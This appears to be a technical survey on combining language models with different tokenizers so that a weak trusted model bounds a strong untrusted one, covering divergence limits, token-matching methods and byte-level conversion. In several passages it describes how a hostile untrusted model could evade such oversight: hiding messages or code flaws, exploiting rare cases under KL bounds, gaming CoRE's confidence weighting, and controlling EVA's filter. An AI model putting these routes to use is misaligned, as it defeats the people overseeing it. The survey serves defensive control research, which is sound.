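# Heterogeneous model ensembles as real-time oversight of language models

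## Tokens, probabilities and what it means to control another model

A heterogeneous model ensemble is a set of two or more language models that differ in training, in family and usually in how they split up text, together with a rule that merges their predictions into one output. Researchers have combined models for decades, mostly because several predictors together tend to make fewer mistakes than one. An ensemble could also provide real-time oversight if it paired a weak but dependable model with a strong one that may not be dependable, and used a rule that limited the strong model's effect on the output, word by word, as the text was generated. Few of the people who developed these methods had oversight in mind. They wanted to raise benchmark scores, reduce verbatim copying of copyrighted books, or restore refusals of dangerous requests after further training had weakened them. The implications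 of their work for control must therefore be partly inferred, starting from how a language model produces text.

### From text to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words so far. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or sometimes single bytes. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can use. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes how it then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text into a new token. A frequent word usually ends up as one token and a rare word as several.

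Given the text so far, the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $u$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

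A decoding method then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which produces generic and often repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "the" about a third of the time. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax changes the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02.

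The chosen token joins the text, and the network computes a fresh distribution for the next position. In the textbook's example "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, where the last token $y_n$ is a special one that marks the end:

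$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Long responses therefore have very small probabilities, which are easier to work with as logarithms. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and a difference of one bit is a factor of two in probability. Because token probabilities are multiplied together, small changes also compound. A rule that doubles the probability of each of twenty successive tokens makes the whole passage about a million times more probable.

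### One word, two tokenizers

A combining rule can line up two next-token distributions entry by entry when both models use the same tokenizer, but developers choose tokenizers separately and their choices differ widely. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen off-the-shelf tokenizers with vocabularies from 259 tokens to more than 256,000. Tokenizers can also differ between models from a single company. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the updated tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input.

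*When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "Incorrect", which one model splits into "Inc", "orr" and "ect" and another has as a single token. Suppose both models give the word a probability of 0.6 at some point in a text. The first model might give 0.75 to "Inc", then 0.8 to "orr", then almost 1 to "ect". The second gives 0.6 to "Incorrect" and practically nothing to "Inc".

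Multiplying the two distributions token by token nearly eliminates the word that both models rate most probable, because "Inc" gets 0.75 times almost nothing and "Incorrect" gets almost nothing times 0.6. Averaging does less damage but is still wrong. It gives 0.375 to "Inc" and 0.30 to "Incorrect", as though these were rival continuations. But the first number is for text that continues with the letters "Inc", so it includes some probability that belongs to "Increase" and "Income", while the second is only for the whole word "Incorrect".

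The ensemble's choice of token can also disrupt the next step. If the ensemble emits "So" as the start of "Sofia", a model whose vocabulary has "Sofia" as one token must continue from a beginning that rarely appeared in its training, and its next distribution may be nonsensical. Yun and colleagues traced runs of corrupted characters to this cause. They compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that any two split only 40–60% of common English words into the same tokens. When they applied an existing averaging method at every token to two of those models, accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell to 59.6%, against 74.8% for the better model alone. Another pair, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, split more than 99% of the same words identically, and the losses were smaller.

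The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A vocabulary that contains "cat" usually also contains "c" and "at", and *Broken Tokens?* points out that the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. A tokenizer always produces the same sequence for a given text, but a model may put some probability on the others. Calculating the probability of a string of characters, rather than a string of tokens, therefore requires deciding how to handle the other sequences.

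### Why pair a weak model with a strong one

The clearest existing example is in copyright. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) combines a small model with a large one. The small model is trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, so it is very unlikely to recite a protected novel, but it writes poorly. The large model is trained on the open web and writes well, but it sometimes reproduces pages of the novel word for word. The method runs both models and keeps the combined distribution within a set distance of the small model's. The large model adds fluency and knowledge within that limit. With a small model of 1.8 billion parameters and a large one of 70 billion, generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the large model alone.

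In oversight generally, a *trusted model* takes the small model's role. It is usually smaller or weaker, and the operator assumes it is very unlikely to produce the harm in question by itself. The *untrusted model* is more capable, and the operator assumes nothing about its outputs. He and colleagues propose their framework for any setting in which a "trusted reference distribution" should bound a more capable process. However, their experiments measured copying, fluency and factual accuracy, and did not include an untrusted model that aims to cause harm.

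Trust in this sense applies only to a particular risk. A model that was not trained on a novel is a sound reference against copying that novel, but it may still write insecure code. Copyright is an unusually favourable case because the operator can inspect the training data and see why the assumption should hold. For sabotage or deception there is no equivalent check, so the assumption has to rest on weaker grounds, such as the small model's limited ability or its test results.

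A more familiar way to use a trusted model is to have it read what the untrusted model has written and flag anything suspicious. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) argues that some harms escape any such reader. A sender can hide a message in ordinary prose, or a flaw in a program, so that provably no inspection of the output will reliably reveal it. Another approach is to compare the probabilities that two models assign to the same response. If the second model would have produced the response with nearly the same probability as the first, then the response is about as safe as the second model, whatever the first was built to do. This works without anyone recognising the hidden message, because an independent model would almost never have chosen the exact wording that carries it.

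The comparison requires access to the probabilities, and they must be reported accurately. Kalai and colleagues' analysis does not cover an adversary who can misreport them. Commercial services do not always offer even coarse control over generation. For example, Willison noted that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature setting.

### Measuring how far two models differ

Suppose only three tokens are possible at one position in a text, two of them good and one harmful. Let T be the trusted model's probability distribution over these tokens and U the untrusted model's.

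| | Good token | Second good token | Harmful token |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (trusted) | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| U (untrusted) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Ratio U/T | 0.07 | 0.17 | 900 |

The *overlap* of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities:

$$\Delta(P, Q) = \sum_y \min\big(P(y), Q(y)\big)$$

The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no tokens in common; with more than two models, the minimum runs over all of them. For T and U it is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.101. It can shrink quickly as outputs get longer. If both models had these distributions at two successive positions, the overlap for the pair of tokens would be about 0.012. Kalai and colleagues warn that for ordinary language models the overlap may be exponentially small in the length of the response.

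The other two measures have a direction. *KL divergence* is the average of the log-ratio between two distributions, taken under the first:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

*Max-divergence*, which is Rényi divergence of infinite order, is the largest log-ratio over any output that $P$ can produce:

$$D_{\max}(P \,\|\, Q) = \max_{y:\,P(y)>0} \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

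The KL divergence from U to T is about 8.5 bits, and the max-divergence is log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. From T to U, they are 3.4 and 3.8 bits. For control, the useful direction is from the ensemble's output to the trusted model, because the danger is an output that the ensemble makes much more probable than the trusted model does.

A bound on max-divergence translates directly into a bound on harm. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, show that if $D_{\max}(P \,\|\, Q) \le k$, then for every set of outputs $E$

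$$P(E) \le 2^k \, Q(E)$$

The proof is that no single output is more than $2^k$ times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$, so the same limit applies to the total probability of any set of outputs. Because the bound holds for every set, nobody has to define in advance which outputs count as harmful.

KL divergence gives a weaker assurance because it is an average, which can hide a rare, extreme case. For example, the distribution (0.666, 0.284, 0.050) has a KL divergence from T of only 0.21 bits, yet it makes the harmful token fifty times as probable as T does. The max-divergence, at 5.6 bits, reflects that increase. Vyas and colleagues obtain a similar inequality for KL by also assuming that the log-ratio stays close to its average and adding a term for the chance that it does not. That assumption may not be reasonable when the untrusted model could be hostile, because a hostile model could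 exploit the rare exceptions.

### Effective control

It is easy to influence an untrusted model without controlling it. For example, an equal average of T and U halves the probability of the harmful token but still leaves it at 0.45. An ensemble gives effective control of a harm only if it meets three conditions.

1. **The limit holds whatever the untrusted model predicts.** A low rate of harm in tests with cooperative models does not meet this condition, because the next distribution from the untrusted model may be unlike any in the tests. What meets it is a bound in terms of the trusted model alone, such as the inequality above.
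2. **The limit acts in time.** It must take effect before the output reaches a user or a machine that acts on it. The rule may work token by token or hold back a complete response until it has passed, but a command that has already run is beyond its reach.
3. **The ensemble is more useful than the trusted model alone.** Otherwise the operator could switch off the untrusted model and lose nothing.

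Any two of these are easy to achieve together. Emitting only the trusted model's tokens provides a perfect limit in time, but no gain. Refusing every request is, as Kalai and colleagues put it, "safe but useless". Emitting the untrusted model's tokens keeps all of that model's usefulness but provides no limit.

The limit on harmful outputs can also make the ensemble less useful, because the inequality holds for every set of outputs, including good ones. Suppose the ensemble may diverge from T by at most one bit, so the harmful third token has a probability of at most 0.002. If that token instead began a correct proof that the weaker model would almost never find, and all the probabilities stayed the same, the cap would still be 0.002. A rule that takes only the two distributions as input must return the same answer in both cases. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss as inherent, because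 a lone "genius" among the models could also be the malicious one.

The ensemble can make a good answer much more likely while keeping a harmful one rare only if the trusted model already gives the good answer a much higher probability. Suppose the trusted model gives a good answer a probability of one in a hundred and a harmful answer one in a billion. An allowance of six bits, a factor of 64, lets the ensemble raise the good answer to as much as 64%, while the harmful one stays below about one in fifteen million even if the untrusted model puts all its probability on it. If the trusted model gave both answers one in a billion, any allowance large enough to make the good answer likely would let the untrusted model make the harmful one just as likely.

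## Matching tokens between vocabularies

No combining rule can apply to two models with different tokenizers until their next-token distributions cover the same list of tokens. The first methods to do this as text is generated, nearly all from 2024, work by translation. They choose a target vocabulary and move each model's probability from its own tokens to tokens in the target. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, write the translation as an alignment matrix $A$, with a row for each token $v$ of the source model and a column for each token $u$ of the target:

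$$\tilde p(u) = \sum_v p(v)\,A(v,u)$$

An entry of 1 sends all of a token's probability to a single token in the other vocabulary. A row loses probability if it sums to less than 1 and creates probability if it sums to more. Even a row that sums to 1 can send all of its probability to the wrong token.

### One word through each method

Take the word "Incorrect" again, which model A splits into "Inc", "orr" and "ect" and model B has as one token. Suppose the models agree completely about the next word. Both give "Incorrect" 0.60, "Increase" 0.10, "Income" 0.05 and "Correct" 0.25, but A has only the last of these as a single token. Their next-token distributions then look quite different:

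| | Inc | Incorrect | Increase | Income | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | not in vocabulary | not in vocabulary | not in vocabulary | 0.25 |
| Model B | almost 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A correct average of two models that agree must return the same four word probabilities, so any change is an error of translation.

*Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community* (Yu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest matrix. Its method, GaC, merges all the vocabularies into a union vocabulary. Each model's matrix contains only zeros and ones, and it copies each token's probability to the same token in the union. GaC averages the copied distributions and draws a token, and each model's tokenizer then converts the text of that token back into the model's own tokens for the next step.

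In the example, the average gives "Inc" 0.375, "Incorrect" 0.30, "Increase" 0.05, "Income" 0.025 and "Correct" 0.25. No probability is lost at this step, because the word "Incorrect" can be produced either directly or through "Inc". If both models give "orr" 0.8 after "Inc", the second route adds 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.30 and the total is 0.60, as it should be. The error can arise at the next step, because B's training text seldom contained "Inc" as a separate token at the start of this word. If B gives "orr" zero probability, the total falls to 0.45.

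Yu and colleagues considered this risk small. They ran 5,000 common English words through the tokenizers of several popular models, found that every pair of tokenizers split more than 90% of the words identically, and concluded that conflicts "can be ignored in most cases". Combining Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B with GaC raised the average score on five benchmarks to 71.1, from 68.3 for the better model alone.

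Yao, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Determine-Then-Ensemble* that the right next token is nearly always among a model's few most probable ones and that the rest of the vocabulary mostly adds noise. Their method, UniTE, uses only the union of the models' top *k* tokens. It processes less than 0.04% as many tokens as earlier methods, and generation takes about 10 milliseconds longer than with a single model. When a candidate is missing from a model's vocabulary, that model's tokenizer splits it into smaller tokens. Zeng and colleagues describe the result as a mapping from a token to its prefix, so with A as the target, the row for "Incorrect" has a 1 under "Inc".

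"Increase" and "Income" also map to "Inc", so B's translated distribution is 0.75 for "Inc" and 0.25 for "Correct", the same as A's. (With *k* set to 3, "Income" would drop off B's list and 0.05 of the probability would be lost.) UniTE is the most accurate method for this one step. However, all of the 0.75 is now on "Inc", so the probability of "Incorrect" depends on the next step. If B again gives "orr" no probability there, "Incorrect" ends up with 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, half of what it should have.

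An older approach, which several of these papers use as a baseline, matches each token to the one with the most similar spelling in the other vocabulary. "Incorrect" is six deletions away from "Inc" but only two from "correct", so B's 0.60 goes to "correct", which means the opposite, unless A also has a lower-case "incorrect". Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration*, tested this matching on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two models combined this way scored 18.5%, while the better of the two scored 53.9% alone. The researchers traced the loss to incomplete words in the output.

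The other two methods compare meanings instead of spellings. They use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network. Xu, Lu and Zhang (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble*, start from the tokens that two vocabularies share, which for LLaMA and TigerBot is 53%. Their method, EVA, has four steps:

1. It fits a linear transformation that brings the two embeddings of each shared token as close together as possible.
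2. It applies the transformation to all the other tokens and scores every pair across the two vocabularies by similarity.
3. It keeps the ten best matches for each token, drops any score below 0.1, and deletes rows in which many tokens have nearly the same score. The last rule is aimed at tokens without meaning, such as two different raw bytes that matched at 0.77.
4. During generation, it multiplies a model's probabilities by the remaining scores and averages the results in the vocabulary of a "pivot" model, the one with the largest vocabulary.

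In the matrix from LLaMA to Baichuan, "your" matched itself at 0.90, while "use" matched "uses" at 0.40 and "utilize" at 0.32. Suppose A is the pivot, "Correct" matches itself at 0.90, and each of the three words missing from A has one near-synonym there at 0.32. B's 0.60 for "Incorrect" then becomes 0.19 for a word such as "wrong", and "Correct" gets 0.225. More than half of B's probability is lost, and "Correct" now scores higher than the replacement for B's most probable word. The total could also exceed 1 if one word had several good matches, because the published equations do not rescale the rows. EVA's experiments always took the most probable token, so only the order of the scores mattered. Together, four models of about 7 billion parameters scored 42.9% on GSM8K, while the best of them alone scored 32.3%.

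Huang and colleagues' method, DeePEn, uses the shared tokens as anchors. It describes every token by the cosine similarity of its embedding to each anchor, then applies a softmax so that the values add up to 1. These descriptions should be roughly the same across models even though the embeddings are not. At each decoding step, DeePEn averages the descriptions of all tokens in each model's vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, and then averages the results across models. To convert this combined average back into token probabilities, it starts from the main model's distribution and takes five gradient steps towards one whose description matches the average.

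Under DeePEn, it is hard to tell which of A's tokens receive B's 0.60. The search raises the probabilities of A's tokens that have a similar pattern of similarities, and "Inc" may not be among them. If A has more tokens than there are anchors, the result is also not unique, because many distributions over A's vocabulary have exactly the same description. DeePEn still improved on the better of two models by 1.4 to 2.7 points on each of six benchmarks. Yu and colleagues reported that it added 7–29% to the time per step, and Yao and colleagues ran into memory limits with vocabularies of more than 120,000 tokens.

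### How often the tokenizers disagree

The case for ignoring mismatches between vocabularies is that models split most common words in the same way. Yao and colleagues found that differences in vocabulary size, which ranged from 32,000 to 102,400 tokens, had little effect on the ensemble. In the 100 responses they read, about 80% of the words were common ones that the models split identically. In *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted about 90% of common English words as single tokens, but they argue that aligning vocabularies always introduces some noise, and they combine whole words instead.

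Some newer models are harder to match because they split words differently. Among InternLM3, Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5, the three models that Yun and colleagues found to differ most, any two split only about half of common words identically, although Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 still agree on nearly all of them. The averaging method that did so badly on MATH500 in their tests was UniTE, combining InternLM3 and Qwen2.5. When it combined Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5, it scored 29.4 points below the better model. UniTE also did worse when answers were longer. On general-knowledge questions, it beat the better of InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 by half a point when they answered directly, but fell 3.5 points short when they reasoned step by step.

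GaC came within 0.6 points of the better model on MATH500 with the same pair, but part of its stability came from combining the models so rarely. Yun and colleagues ran a version that combines them only when the main model's top probability is below 0.5, which was about 1% of tokens. Their own remedy also skips positions where the tokenizers disagree, and it raised UniTE's accuracy from 59.6% to 77.4% while combining under 4% of tokens. Combining this rarely makes sense for accuracy, but it is poorly suited to oversight if the main model is the untrusted one, because that model then writes nearly all of the text alone.

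### Misaligned tokens as a cause of failure

Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the mapping itself produced the wrong answer. They asked two models what the adrenal gland makes that the sympathetic nervous system needs. The expected answer was "epinephrine". After "epineph", the assistant model gave a high probability to the token "rine", but the mapping matrix transferred that probability to a token made of a space and the letter "r". The ensemble selected that token and wrote "epineph rine".

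Mistakes like this leave a trace. On 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, misaligned tokens had larger gaps than correctly aligned ones between the assistant's translated probability and the average of all the models. CoRE, the correction that Zeng and colleagues propose, uses the gap as a warning sign. Let $p^*$ be the plain average of the main model's distribution and the translated ones. Each token from assistant $i$ gets a consistency score

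$$s_i(v) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\tilde p_i(v) - p^*(v)|}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma = 0.5$$

and CoRE multiplies the token's probability by that score. It also weights each model as a whole by the sum of its scores divided by the entropy of its distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this favours models that agree with the others and are sure of themselves. The main model's tokens keep their full probabilities, since they need no translation. A version that also penalised the main model did worse.

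Zeng and colleagues added CoRE to four ways of matching tokens and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

| Matching method | Two models | Two models with CoRE | Three models | Three models with CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest spelling | 61.62 | 64.64 | 59.11 | 65.51 |
| UniTE | 63.78 | 65.09 | 63.00 | 65.72 |
| GaC | 64.40 | 65.04 | 64.22 | 65.80 |
| EVA | 65.36 | 65.65 | 65.24 | 65.75 |

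CoRE helps most where the matching is crudest and barely helps EVA, whose two-model scores fell slightly on two of the benchmarks. CoRE also fixed 17 cases in which an ensemble had done worse than its best member. When the researchers corrupted up to 20% of the rows in the matrix, accuracy fell by 4.25 points without CoRE and by 0.38 with it. The scores of the best single model on each benchmark average 65.3, a comparison the table leaves out. CoRE therefore mostly reverses the losses caused by combining models and adds little beyond that.

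The formula is awkward for oversight because, with only two models, an untrusted model can raise its own weight by being more confident, though confidence may be a reasonable guide to quality among honest models. Because $p^*$ lies halfway between the two models, the gap can never exceed 0.5 and the score can never fall below $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Both models also have the same gaps, so their summed scores cancel and entropy alone sets their weights. In the previous section's example, T gives the harmful token 0.001 and U gives it 0.90. With T as the main model, CoRE gives the token about 0.34 after rescaling, compared with 0.45 for a plain average. But if U gave the token 0.999, U's entropy would be so low that it would receive 99% of the weight, and the token would end up at about 0.96, compared with 0.50 for a plain average.

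EVA has a filter with a similar weakness. It excludes a model from the average whenever that model's top token is not among the top few tokens of any other model. With only two models, the untrusted model's ranking therefore determines whether the trusted model is counted.

### What a limit needs from the translation

For control, the choice of target vocabulary matters more than the matching method. EVA's target is the model with the largest vocabulary, and Huang and colleagues choose the best-performing model. In an oversight ensemble, both rules would tend to select the untrusted model, U. If the trusted model, T, is the target instead, its distribution needs no translation, and a limit of the form $P(y) \le 2^k\,T(y)$ applies to its exact probabilities. This limit holds whatever U predicts, so it also holds when U's predictions are badly translated. Mapping errors still make the ensemble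 less useful, because U has to continue from fragments such as "Inc".

Translating the trusted model is much riskier. Suppose that in an instruction about audit logs, T assigns a probability of 0.90 to "enable" and 0.001 to "disable". Words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are often close. If a matrix like EVA's matches "enable" to "disable" with a weight of 0.15, the translated T assigns "disable" about 0.136. A one-bit allowance would let the ensemble raise that to 0.27, when the correct ceiling is 0.002. This error might never show up on an accuracy benchmark, since "enable" remains the most probable word.

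DeePEn's shared space is poorly suited to measuring a limit for a different reason. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so after the softmax every entry in a description is within a factor of $e^2$ of the average entry. Two distributions in that space therefore can't differ by more than a factor of $e^4$, or about 5.8 bits. If U makes a token a million times more probable than T does, the gap is 20 bits, but it would measure at most 5.8 bits in the shared space.

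Union vocabularies make it hard to apply a veto to tokens the trusted model lacks. GaC sets the trusted model's probability for these tokens to zero, even when the word is a natural choice. A veto that fires on low trusted probabilities would therefore block "Incorrect" every time the untrusted model proposed it as a single token. If the builder exempts missing tokens from the veto, the untrusted model can emit any of them unchecked. Prefix matching avoids both problems but can be too lenient, because the trusted model's 0.75 for "Inc" includes probability that belongs to other words. The correct probability for "Incorrect" is 0.75 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.60, and computing it takes two more predictions from the trusted model.

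Top-*k* lists remove the small probabilities that a limit depends on. EVA keeps only the 320 most probable tokens of each distribution. Hao and colleagues replace whatever falls outside their short lists with a fixed value of 10⁻⁹. Suppose the trusted model gives a useful but unusual token one chance in ten thousand and a harmful one a chance in a billion. If both fall off the list, assigning them zero blocks both, while assigning them a fixed value gives both the same ceiling. A limit therefore has to preserve the difference between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹, even though Yao and colleagues may well be right that the tail is noise when choosing the best token.

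Rescaling a shortened list adds another error. If the trusted model's top tokens hold 98% of its probability, rescaling them to 1 raises each token's probability by about 2%, or 0.03 bits. Over 500 tokens, that could loosen a limit on the whole response by nearly 15 bits. A builder can avoid most of this error by shortening only the untrusted model's list and looking up each candidate in the trusted model's full distribution.

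### Measuring the mapping error

All of these papers judge a translation by benchmark accuracy, which is a poor measure of how well rare tokens are matched. A builder could begin with the share of tokens that map one to one. Counting vocabulary entries, as Xu and colleagues do, gives every token equal weight. Counting common words, as Yu and colleagues do, favours the easy cases. It would be more informative to weight each token by the probability the trusted model gives it on text from the intended use, and to calculate the share separately for the words a veto has to catch.

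The next quantity is the probability lost at each step, which is one minus the sum of the translated distribution. This would reveal the shrinkage in the EVA example but miss the spelling-based match from "Incorrect" to "correct", which loses no probability. The builder therefore also needs a reference for where the probability should have gone. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) provides one by showing how to convert a model to a smaller vocabulary without changing the probability of any text. Exact conversion to bytes is a special case. Even if exact conversion is too slow to run at every position, it can be used to check a sample of them.

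Any gap between the translated trusted model $\tilde T$ and the exact one $T$ adds directly to the limit. If the translation never overstates a token's probability by more than $\varepsilon$ bits, then

$$P(y) \le 2^k\,\tilde T(y) \le 2^{k+\varepsilon}\,T(y)$$

An average error is not enough here, for the same reason that KL divergence was a weaker assurance than max-divergence. In the "enable" example, $\varepsilon$ is about 7 bits, so a nominal allowance of one bit is actually about eight bits. The errors also add up across tokens. Sampling can reveal a large $\varepsilon$ but cannot rule one out, so a firm guarantee needs either an exact conversion or the trusted model's own vocabulary as the target.

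Yun and colleagues' rule for skipping positions decodes the text up to a given token and checks whether the other model's tokenizer also has a boundary there. The share of positions that fail this check measures how often one of the models has to continue from a fragment. Rare words such as "epinephrine" would barely affect an average over mostly common words, so a builder should report the share separately for the kinds of text on which tokenizers differ most, such as source code, long numbers, chemical and drug names, and languages other than English.

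Zeng and colleagues also ran a corruption test, in which they altered rows of the matrix at random and measured accuracy. To adapt it for oversight, the builder could alter the rows for tokens that the veto must catch and count how many harmful continuations then get through.

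## Converting both models to bytes

The translation methods move at least one model's predictions into a vocabulary that the model does not use. However, every tokenizer works on the same text, which a computer stores as bytes, with one byte for each English letter and usually three for a Chinese character. A builder can therefore convert each model separately into one that predicts the next byte. Both models then produce distributions over the same 256 possible bytes, which any combining rule can compare entry by entry. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses byte strings as a common space for this reason, and Anchored Decoding has a byte-level version.

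Models A and B agree about the next word but split it differently. As byte predictors, both give "I" a probability of 0.75 and "C" 0.25. Once the text reaches "Inc", both give "o" 0.65/0.75, or 0.87, because "Incorrect" and "Income" both continue that way. After "Inco", both give "r" 0.60/0.65, or 0.92. Averaging two identical distributions changes nothing, so the ensemble gives "Incorrect" the correct probability, 0.75 × 0.87 × 0.92 = 0.60. GaC and UniTE reached that figure only if B could continue sensibly from the fragment "Inc". Here B never has to, because it can still treat "Incorrect" as one token while the ensemble generates the word byte by byte.

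### Prompts that end inside a token

Text that grows one byte at a time usually stops in the middle of a token, and language models handle such text badly. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Hello wor". The tokenizer of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, splits this into "Hello" and " wor", and the model then gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, the same model gives " world" a probability of about 0.03, which is about sixty times higher even though the prompt contains none of the word.

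This happens because the tokenizer always encodes " world" as a single token, so the model's training text never contained " wor" followed by "ld". It is an example of the *prompt boundary problem*, in which the end of a prompt forces a token boundary where the tokenizer would not have put one. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun et al., 2024) shows that a single space can trigger it. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98 and completes the proverb. Adding a space to the end of the prompt lowers the probability of "one" to 0.0000005, and the model continues with "ills of the world".

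Hayase and colleagues tested OLMo2-1B on 100,000 English documents, each cut off at a random character. When they tokenized the cut text directly, the model's most likely continuation had the right next character only 29.5% of the time. Their conversion method, ByteSampler, raised this to 81.6%. A common remedy called token healing removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model generate a replacement that starts with the same letters. It was right 71.6% of the time, or 76.3% when two tokens were removed.

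Token healing fails when the tokenizer has made a wrong split before the last token. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the end of "Hello, worl" into " wor" and "l". Removing the "l" leaves " wor", and Vieira and colleagues found that the model then writes "worlwide".

### Summing over every tokenization

The correct approach is to ask how probable it is that the model's text begins with a given string, however the model splits it. Let $s$ be the text so far and $b$ a possible next byte. Then

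$$p(b \mid s) = \frac{p(sb)}{p(s)}, \qquad p(s) = \sum_{t \in C(s)} P(t)$$

where $P(t)$ is the ordinary token-level probability of the token sequence $t$. The set $C(s)$, which Vieira and colleagues call the covering, contains every token sequence that spells out $s$, with only the last token allowed to run past the end. For "Hello wor", it includes "Hello" followed by " world", so the probability of the whole word counts towards the next byte "l".

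This formula is exact but far too slow to use directly, because the covering can grow exponentially with the length of the text. For "Hello, worl", GPT-2's covering has 36,608 members. But a few of them have nearly all the probability, and the sequence "Hello", ",", " world" alone has 98.2%.

Vieira and colleagues therefore also offer a beam-search approximation. At each byte, it groups the sequences that differ only in their last token and keeps the *K* most probable groups, so the running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, raising *K* from 2 to 8 cut the error by about three quarters, while speed fell from 36 to 27 bytes per second. Raising *K* further barely reduced the error.

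The probability of the next byte is easy to compute at a token boundary, where it is the sum of the probabilities of all the tokens that start with that byte. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), which uses byte predictions from token-level models to train byte-level ones, notes that this sum is exact. Inside a token, the paper's simple sum stays exact if all the possible tokens have the same length. If one is shorter, the model can reach the same bytes by adding a second token, which requires another prediction.

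### The valid covering tree

The covering becomes manageable if it leaves out sequences that the tokenizer never produces. A token sequence is *valid* if decoding it to text and tokenizing that text again returns the same sequence. For example, "Hello", " world" is valid, while "Hello", " wor", "ld" is not.

Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, use this restriction to search from the end of the text. They try every token that could cover the last few bytes. For each one, the text before it must have its standard tokenization, so there is only one candidate to check. After this initial search, each further byte takes a single run of the model.

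ByteSampler stores the valid token sequences in a *valid covering tree*. Each path through the tree spells out the text so far, and only its last token may extend past the end of that text. A sequence is valid exactly when every neighbouring pair of tokens in it is valid, so ByteSampler needs to check only the pairs. This works because byte-pair encoding never undoes a merge. A sequence is therefore invalid only if a merge would cross the boundary between two of its tokens, and those two tokens are enough to tell whether that happens.

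The tree also stays small because byte-pair encoding needs to look only a limited distance ahead to settle each token, so all paths share the same tokens until near the end of the text. Hayase and colleagues call this shared part the trunk. To find the next-byte distribution, ByteSampler groups the ends of the branches by the byte that follows the current text and adds up the probabilities in each group. When the current text is "Inc", for example, model B's branches "Incorrect" and "Income" go into the group for "o", and "Increase" goes into the group for "r".

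When the ensemble emits a new byte, ByteSampler updates the tree in three steps:

1. It finds any path that ended exactly where the text ended and adds every valid next token to it.
2. It deletes the branches that do not match the new byte. If the byte is "o", "Increase" disappears.
3. If all the remaining paths start with the same token, that token is certain and moves to the trunk.

Hayase and colleagues compared the cost of the exact methods on 10,000 random strings of 100 characters. They counted how many tokens the model must process to handle the end of each string correctly:

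| Method | Tokens processed | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tokenization, without correction | 23.51 | 0 |
| Full covering (Vieira and colleagues) | 2.12 × 10³⁰ | 2.12 × 10³⁰ |
| Search from the end (Phan and colleagues) | 72.99 | 49.47 |
| The same search, reusing earlier computation | 25.61 | 2.09 |
| ByteSampler (Hayase and colleagues) | 24.24 | 0.72 |

In a test of the beam approximation with a Llama 3 model, a beam of three matched ByteSampler's accuracy at predicting text but ran empty on 1.5% of the strings. A beam of one ran empty on 26%. In an oversight ensemble, an empty beam would leave the trusted model with no prediction, so the builder would have to treat it as a veto.

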